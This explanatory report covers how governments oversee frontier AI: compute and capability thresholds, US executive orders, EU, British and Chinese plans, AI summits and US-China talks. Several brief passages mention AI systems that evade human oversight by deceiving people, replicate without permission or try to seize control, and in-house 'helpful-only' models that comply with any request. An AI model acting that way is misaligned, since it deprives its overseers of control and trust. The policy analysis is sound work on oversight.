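# How governments set objectives and oversight for frontier AI development

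## What counts as frontier AI, and how can a government oversee it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model learns from a broad body of text, images and computer code, so it can draft a contract, find a flaw in a program or answer a question about chemistry. The frontier moves whenever someone trains a more capable model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven such models in May 2026: five from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), one from Mistral in France and one from DeepSeek in China. Any such list is out of date within months, while a law usually has to last for years.

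Very few companies can afford to build frontier AI systems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms at five to ten. Governments care about these systems because the abilities that make a model useful could also help someone attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon, and because a model that works on its own may act against its makers' wishes. Experts dispute how likely this is and how to measure it. A government that wants to act anyway needs a definition because, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, nobody can enforce or obey a rule without some way to tell whether a product falls under it.

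### Compute, company size and tested capability

Most laws draw the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus.) For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust it. European Union law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. State laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26, ten times higher, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

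Training compute is a useful way to define frontier AI because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, and both relationships have weakened.

A fixed compute threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover more models each year as computing gets cheaper. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI trends, identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. These projections date from May 2025 and cover only notable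 models, so the range matters more than the central estimate.

A training-compute threshold can also miss strong models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search. OpenAI had focused on post-training, in which a model that has already learned to predict text practises reasoning and other tasks. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. A legal threshold set between the two models would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

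Even counting the compute used to train a model is ambiguous. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must include the compute that generated synthetic training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. Lawmakers have to write the answers into law, and two states may write them differently.

A government can instead base its rules on the company. California applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base the trigger solely on a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute, whatever models it builds. Their best example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered it. Such a rule could also cover company practices,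 such as how a developer guards its secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Its weakness is that it can miss newcomers. A small firm can distil a model, which means training a cheap one to imitate an expensive one, and gain much of its ability without the revenue or spending that would bring the firm under the law. Revenue is the worse measure here, since a young laboratory may spend heavily before it sells anything.

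Tested capability is the criterion closest to what worries governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, says capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than compute thresholds are, but warns that capability alone may miss how people will use a system. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, a developer also cannot know at the outset whether the law will apply. The test results also depend on who picks the tests.

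DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appeared in April 2026, shows the markers pulling apart. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for the sum. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for any one token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters cost arithmetic, so:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the American line and a hair under the European one. The sum leaves out post-training, which may well carry the total past 10^25. To reach 10^26, though, post-training would have had to use more than nine times the compute of pre-training. (It also raises the counting problem in earnest: DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field and then distilled them into one. Do the experts count?)

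The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with developers, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, and so about eight months behind the best American models. A legal capability threshold set at GPT-5's level would cover V4 Pro, which the 10^26 compute threshold does not. A capability threshold that moved with the frontier might not cover it either, since V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's cyber benchmark, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had appeared level with rivals only two months old, which is a good argument against letting developers choose the tests.

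The gap may widen. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later model, with at most 16 billion active parameters, matches V4 Pro before post-training. This result comes from DeepSeek's internal tests, so it needs an outside check.

Compute is still useful. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way to update the number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against letting compute decide high-stakes questions directly. This seems right, because a government can use compute to decide early on which models to examine, but it can find out what those models can do only by testing them.

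### What a government can see, and when

During training, a government could learn how much compute a company plans to use and where. It could learn much less about the result, because a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to judge when it is half-trained. To stop a run, the government would need either a licence requirement for training or an order against that particular run, and officials would have to act on a forecast of how the model would turn out.

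Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This can be risky because companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or launch new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that make them, and found hardly any governance of such use.

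When a company uses an AI system only internally, a government sees almost nothing unless the company tells it, because there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers to probe the system. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws address internal use through periodic summaries, but leave key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. A 2025 federal bill would have enforced its rules only on external release. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. AI companies could in principle have them too, but the inspectors would have to assess a system that staff continuously retrain and reconfigure, with no obvious point at which it is finished.

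Release is the natural point for a check because there is a date and a product. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a voluntary arrangement, with a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models qualify. A company that keeps a released model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it. If it publishes the weights (the trained parameters), as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, anyone can run a copy. This allowed CAISI to test V4 Pro on rented cloud machines, but it also means that no government can recall the copies.

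After release, more information about a model becomes available from users, journalists and mandatory incident reports. The model's abilities can also change. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model often performs better with more computing time or new software around it, so an assessment made at release may not hold a year later. A government can still intervene against a hosted model. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic said it could not verify nationality in real time and switched both off for everyone.

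### The instruments, from promise to ban

The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company promises precautions; breaking the promise carries no penalty of its own | Developers' own safety frameworks |
| Duty to publish | The developer must disclose its safety policy or its risk assessments | Transparency reports under California's law |
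| Duty to report incidents | The developer must tell an authority about serious failures by a deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York's law as signed in December 2025 |
| Third-party audit | An outside body checks whether the developer follows its policy or the law | Kwon and Casper found no independent check in either state's law in January 2026 |
| Government testing | Officials examine the model themselves | CAISI's work with developers |
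| Licensing | Nobody may train or release a model until an authority approves | Executive Order 14409 stops short of this |
| Emergency order | An authority halts a particular model or service at once | The June 2026 directive to Anthropic |
| Prohibition | The law bans a kind of system or use outright | The EU ban on AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people |

The order is approximate. Voluntary government testing, for instance, binds a developer less than a duty to publish does, because the developer can decline. An audit is only as demanding as the text the auditor checks against, so a company can easily comply with a vague safety policy. An emergency order is powerful, but it usually comes after the model is in use.

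A company can rewrite safety promises that it wrote itself. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have backed away from their own safety promises or found ways around them over the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding rules, so this claim comes from one side of the argument.

### Three meanings of "mandatory pre-deployment assessment"

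People who call for mandatory assessment before release may have any of three quite different rules in mind.

A government can require developers to assess their own models, as EU law already does for models with systemic risk. The developer runs the tests and writes up the results, which an authority may read later. A developer could still find a danger, record it and release the model, unless another rule sets how safe the model must be.

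**The government may examine the model.** This takes access, skilled staff and time. The examination can be voluntary, as under Executive Order 14409, or compulsory, as in the 2025 federal bill, which would have let officials request code, data and model weights. An examiner who finds something alarming can warn the company or the public, but needs separate authority to delay the launch.

**The government may refuse the release.** The law must then set a standard that a model can fail, name an official to decide and, in most legal systems, provide some route of appeal. The Congressional Research Service finds no such preclearance requirement in the June order, but ARI (2026) asserted in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Both could be true, because officials can pressure a company without having the formal power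 to block a release.

A country can adopt any one of these rules without the others. The directive to Anthropic halted two models in a country with no licensing system, while a law could require companies to test their own models exhaustively without giving any official the power to act on the results. So when a company or minister endorses "mandatory testing", the phrase alone doesn't specify who would run the tests or who could block a model.

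### How the question reached governments, 2023–2025

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 started the public debate. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP that no model on the market had yet crossed. A few weeks later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) called for strong oversight and transparent reporting on the most advanced systems. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared competing proposals from OpenAI, the AI Now Institute, academic researchers and the state of California.

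California's SB 1047 became the main American test. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model that could be expected to perform as well. After industry objections, legislators narrowed the bill by replacing the capability clause with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and the case for counting training compute began to look weaker.

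President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In February, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still stated that no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 did so that month. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) returned to the subject for the state in June. Binding rules soon followed. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, California's governor signed a new, lighter frontier law, SB 53, on 29 September, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December.

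## What do governments say they want from advanced AI?

The laws of late 2025 specify what developers must publish and report, but contain very little about what legislators hoped AI would become. Governments state those hopes in executive orders, national plans and summit declarations. Most of these are economic documents, written to attract investment or speed up adoption, with safety as a condition or a separate chapter.

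Four questions are useful for comparing these texts. Does the text describe an end state? Does it rank its aims, so that an official knows which should yield when two conflict? Does it set a target that could be missed? Does it set out what to do if AI comes to exceed human ability or starts improving itself? A steel strategy can leave out the last question, but an AI strategy has less reason to. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

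### The American goal is dominance

Three days after he returned to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its policy clause, in the Federal Register (2025), commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The stated reasons are national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Read literally, the clause makes dominance a means to these three ends, which it doesn't rank.

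The wording had shifted by December 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to block state AI rules. The order opens with the claim that American leadership will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". The sentence now lists dominance among the benefits and no longer mentions human flourishing. A preamble is limited evidence of a government's aims, but officials have mostly used similar language since.

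The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan says this race matters because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It compares this with the space race but describes no equivalent of the Moon landing that would mark the finish. A White House fact sheet of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sums up the plan as a call for "examining and removing onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. That summary reflects the plan's emphasis but omits its support for research into how to understand and control AI systems, and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

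Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the first of these American texts to put security beside innovation in its policy clause. Its aim is to "promote AI innovation and security by working collaboratively with the private sector". In the rest of the clause, security mostly means computer security: hardening government and private networks, stopping adversaries from stealing American technology, and building AI-enabled capabilities. The clause doesn't rank innovation and security, but a later provision comes close to doing so by barring officials from reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. If voluntary cooperation proves too weak, officials must find another legal basis for stronger measures.

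Trump's remarks about winning are no more specific than the plan. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and that the United States leads China "by a lot". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came closer to describing the future he wants. He said "a prosperous future" would come from sovereign nations that adopt the technology, responsible companies that build it and people who refuse to let fear rule them (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). That future does not include a global regulator, and in January he had told Congress that the administration would keep pushing back against global AI governance at the UN and the G7 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

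On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, said on television that the goal is "to make sure that we continue to win", and to do so responsibly. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he added that the government won't simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. On whether to slow down, he argued that there is no "magical kill switch", since adversaries would carry on regardless. That assumes adversaries can't be brought to slow down too, which depends partly on diplomacy.

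### The order that renamed AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* carries the full text. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep their wording, and statutes keep theirs because only Congress can change them.

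The official reason for the change of name is that current systems do far more than imitate human intelligence, so the old name undersells them. The *Hindustan Times* reports that the White House also wanted to improve the technology's image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump's complaint at the UN that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" supports this explanation.

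For now, the new term, "super intelligence", means the same as the old one. The order uses the definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The federal executive's use of "super intelligence" therefore includes systems such as spam filters.

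Section 3(b) is the part with possible legal consequences. It gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation with a new federal definition. He had to assess whether it should modify, widen or replace the existing definition of AI, list the statutes that would need matching changes, and recommend any further executive action. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that government contracts, grant programmes and reporting duties rely on the current definition, so a different one could change what they cover. It also raises the possibility of the package displacing state AI laws through federal preemption, which the order does not mention.

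By early December, no news outlet had reported that Kratsios had delivered the draft. That is only weak evidence that he hadn't, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes. It would be hard to turn the definition into a test that a model could pass or fail, because it has to reflect "the capabilities described in section 1", and section 1 describes systems that amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity.

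On the day of the deadline, Trump was still promoting the term "super intelligence". He criticised a Fox News journalist for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the post. Trump did not explain what power Atkins would use or whom the rule would bind. The September order does not clarify this, since Arnold & Porter's lawyers find that it puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty.

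Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work, which is the sense Wang had in mind. Because the federal executive now uses the word for AI in general, it has no separate official name for this more advanced kind, which worries many of the people who build AI. VOA quotes a Democratic congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence". She means the hypothetical future kind, but under the September definition her proposal would ban all AI, including spam filters.

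### European, British and Chinese aims

The European Union states in Article 1 of the AI Act that the law is meant to improve the working of the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The market comes first because the EU relied mainly on its treaty power to harmonise market rules, so it had to present the Act as a market measure. Article 1 contains no rule for cases where uptake and protection conflict, although "while ensuring" makes protection sound like a condition on everything else.

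In April 2025 the European Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make Europe a global leader in AI and focuses mostly on building infrastructure. It proposes up to five "gigafactories", very large computing sites for training advanced models, and sets a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, which published it in January 2025 and accepted all fifty of his recommendations. The plan says Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", meaning that it should have its own companies at the frontier instead of only buying from abroad. It calls for at least a twentyfold increase in public AI computing capacity by 2030. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it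 more on dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons. This narrowed the institute's public brief, but its researchers still study how people might lose control of AI.

China's main domestic text on AI focuses on spreading its use. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" guidelines in August 2025, calling for every major sector to adopt AI, from factories to schools to local government. Under the guidelines, adoption of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China should have entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The guidelines leave the meaning of adoption rather open, which will make the percentages easier to reach. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership included AI Plus in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which call for fully implementing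 the initiative, taking the lead in industrial applications, and strengthening AI governance.

Beijing uses different language for foreign audiences. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it treats AI as an international public good and calls for open cooperation, respect for sovereignty and help for poorer countries to build capacity. It also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation at the same time. Some of this is surely just diplomacy, but it gives other governments something to hold China to, and Kratsios's speech contains nothing comparable.

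| Document | End state | Are the aims ranked? | Target that someone could miss | If AI exceeds people or improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179 (US, January 2025) | Lasting dominance | Dominance serves three ends, in no order | None | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan (US, July 2025) | Victory in a race without a finish | No | No figure for the outcome | Research on control, no instruction |
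| Executive Order 14409 (US, June 2026) | None | Not in the policy clause | Deadlines for agencies only | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14434 (US, September 2026) | A "new era" | No | Draft definition by 28 November | A new name |
| AI Act, Article 1 (EU, 2024) | A working market in trustworthy AI | No | None | Nothing in Article 1 |
| AI Continent Action Plan (EU, April 2025) | European leadership | No | Triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | No instruction |
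| AI Opportunities Action Plan (Britain, January 2025) | Britain as an "AI maker" | No | Twenty times the public computing by 2030 | No instruction |
| AI Plus, carried into the five-year plan (China, 2025–26) | An "intelligent society" from 2035 | No | 70% adoption by 2027, 90% by 2030 | No instruction |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (China, July 2025) | AI as a shared public good | No | None | No instruction |

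Every numerical target in the table is for computing capacity or use. None sets a safety goal, such as a limit on serious incidents or a minimum share of frontier models tested by outsiders. The public can therefore use these targets to judge whether a minister has failed on data centres, but not on safety.

The last column is nearly empty, though officials know about the problem. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. A Chinese standards committee went further in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which mentions the risk that AI might gather outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from people. Both texts treat this as a risk to assess, but neither sets out what should happen if an assessment finds it.

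### What governments have agreed at summits and the UN

At least at first, governments were more open about AI's dangers in joint statements than in most of their national plans. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting.

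The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific text of the series. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by replicating and adapting without permission. They also agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, with proposals to be ready for the next summit, in Paris. They did not finish this work, which would have given governments the start of a common answer to the question that their national plans avoid.

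The French hosts of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 shifted the agenda towards investment, public-interest AI and the environment. About sixty countries signed a statement that AI should be inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, but it set no risk thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

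The United States rejoined the signatories at India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including China and Britain. It focused on wide access to AI, economic growth and social good, with secure and trusted AI as one item among several. Kratsios told the summit that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the commitments are voluntary. Over the four summits, the number of signatories grew while the declarations became less substantial. Terms with no clear test, such as "trustworthy", replaced Seoul's description of a model that deceives its overseers.

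The UN has set up more durable institutions, although they have little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. The panel must write an annual report that informs policy but does not prescribe it. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. At best, the panel could settle some of the facts about AI, as scientific assessments have for climate change, while governments continue to disagree about what to do.

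### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have returned to direct talks on the technology. Their officials had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held the first AI session within their trade consultations, during a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

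China and the United States describe their agreement slightly differently. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Its report uses only the term "artificial intelligence", while the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also claimed that Xi had accepted the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

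Around 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other promptly of something serious. Pre-release testing is an unexpected topic for an administration that rejects international control of AI, but sharing methods doesn't bind either government. It is unclear from public accounts whether the November round took place or whether the channel was working by then. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report on the two leaders' next meeting, on 19 November, says the channel's details had yet to be agreed.

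That meeting, in Shenzhen, produced the boldest claim so far. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, including two narrower statements. He said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. Under the narrower version, a commander could launch an operation and leave every choice of target to machines.

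VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese account is broader. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was a proposal about all AI, and Xinhua doesn't report that Trump accepted it. The better precedent is a much narrower commitment that the White House published in November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

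Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. This would still satisfy Bessent's formula, because a human would be "involved".

In Shenzhen, Trump also gave what may be his fullest statement of his view of AI. He called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", said "we have to watch it", and promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

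## How does the United States review models before release?

Officially, the US government reviews frontier models before release only if the developer agrees. It does so through CAISI's testing agreements and, since June 2026, through Executive Order 14409, which lets the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decide which models should be examined more closely. Within four weeks of the order, OpenAI had held back a model's public launch at officials' request. The administration keeps its rules for these reviews secret.

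### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The immediate cause of the order was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic claimed that Mythos could exploit software security flaws at an unprecedented pace. It decided against a public release and instead gave the model to a small group of companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Banks were worried, and officials discussed Mythos repeatedly, according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

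Officials first wanted much more time with new models than they eventually got. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. A former official explained the thinking in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests, telling the agencies what they expected a model to do, and the agencies now felt ready to find out for themselves.

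Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an investor who had served as Trump's AI adviser, had each spoken to him since the previous evening, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). The leaked draft was voluntary for developers and already ruled out licensing, as Görgen points out, so it is hard to see what it would have blocked. Three weeks before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medicine off the market, but the draft contained no such power.

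Twelve days later Trump signed a version that replaced the 90 days with 30. The cut is smaller than it looks because the two periods are counted back from different events. CyberScoop's sources described 90 days before public release, whereas the signed order allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners might then use it for weeks before the public can, and the order doesn't limit how long that stage lasts. Press reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a wait before public launch.

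### The order, step by step

The text in the Federal Register sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August.
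2. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The terms of access must protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders.
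4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The choice of partners explains much of the design. A delay before general release gives defenders a head start, which is useful even if the reviewers find nothing alarming in the model. If a new model can find unnoticed flaws, for example, a power company will want to find them in its own systems before a criminal does. Another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with such tools. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

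The procedure ends with the choice of partners. It sets no standard that a model has to meet and includes no instructions for an official who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" but leaves officials' powers under other laws intact. Officials used such powers later in June, when they issued an export order against Anthropic's models.

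The order's tests cover only cyber capability. Its text does not mention biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. Agencies might well look for other dangers if the terms of access allow it, but only in models that meet the cyber threshold.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

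The first known case came before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the government. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relays a report that the national cyber director's office and the White House science office had raised concerns.

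OpenAI said publicly that it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, and had restricted access "at their request", according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. It called this a temporary step and argued that the arrangement shouldn't become permanent, because it keeps useful tools from businesses, developers and the security professionals who defend networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quotes both remarks. He reportedly told his staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, which cites The Information.

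If Altman's description is right, this went further than the order. Under the order, the developer and the government select partners together for models above a threshold, which the agencies still had five weeks to finish setting. OpenAI assessed Sol as below the company's "critical" level for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a working attack by itself. A company's assessment of its own product isn't conclusive, and the government may have had good reasons to disagree, but it didn't publish any.

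The restriction lasted about two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), so OpenAI was right that it would be short. Kundu calls it a directive, while OpenAI calls it a request. Nothing in the June order obliged OpenAI to agree. But the government had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, which made it a bad time for a conflict with the government. De Mooy thinks developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already called the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

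### The confidential framework

A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

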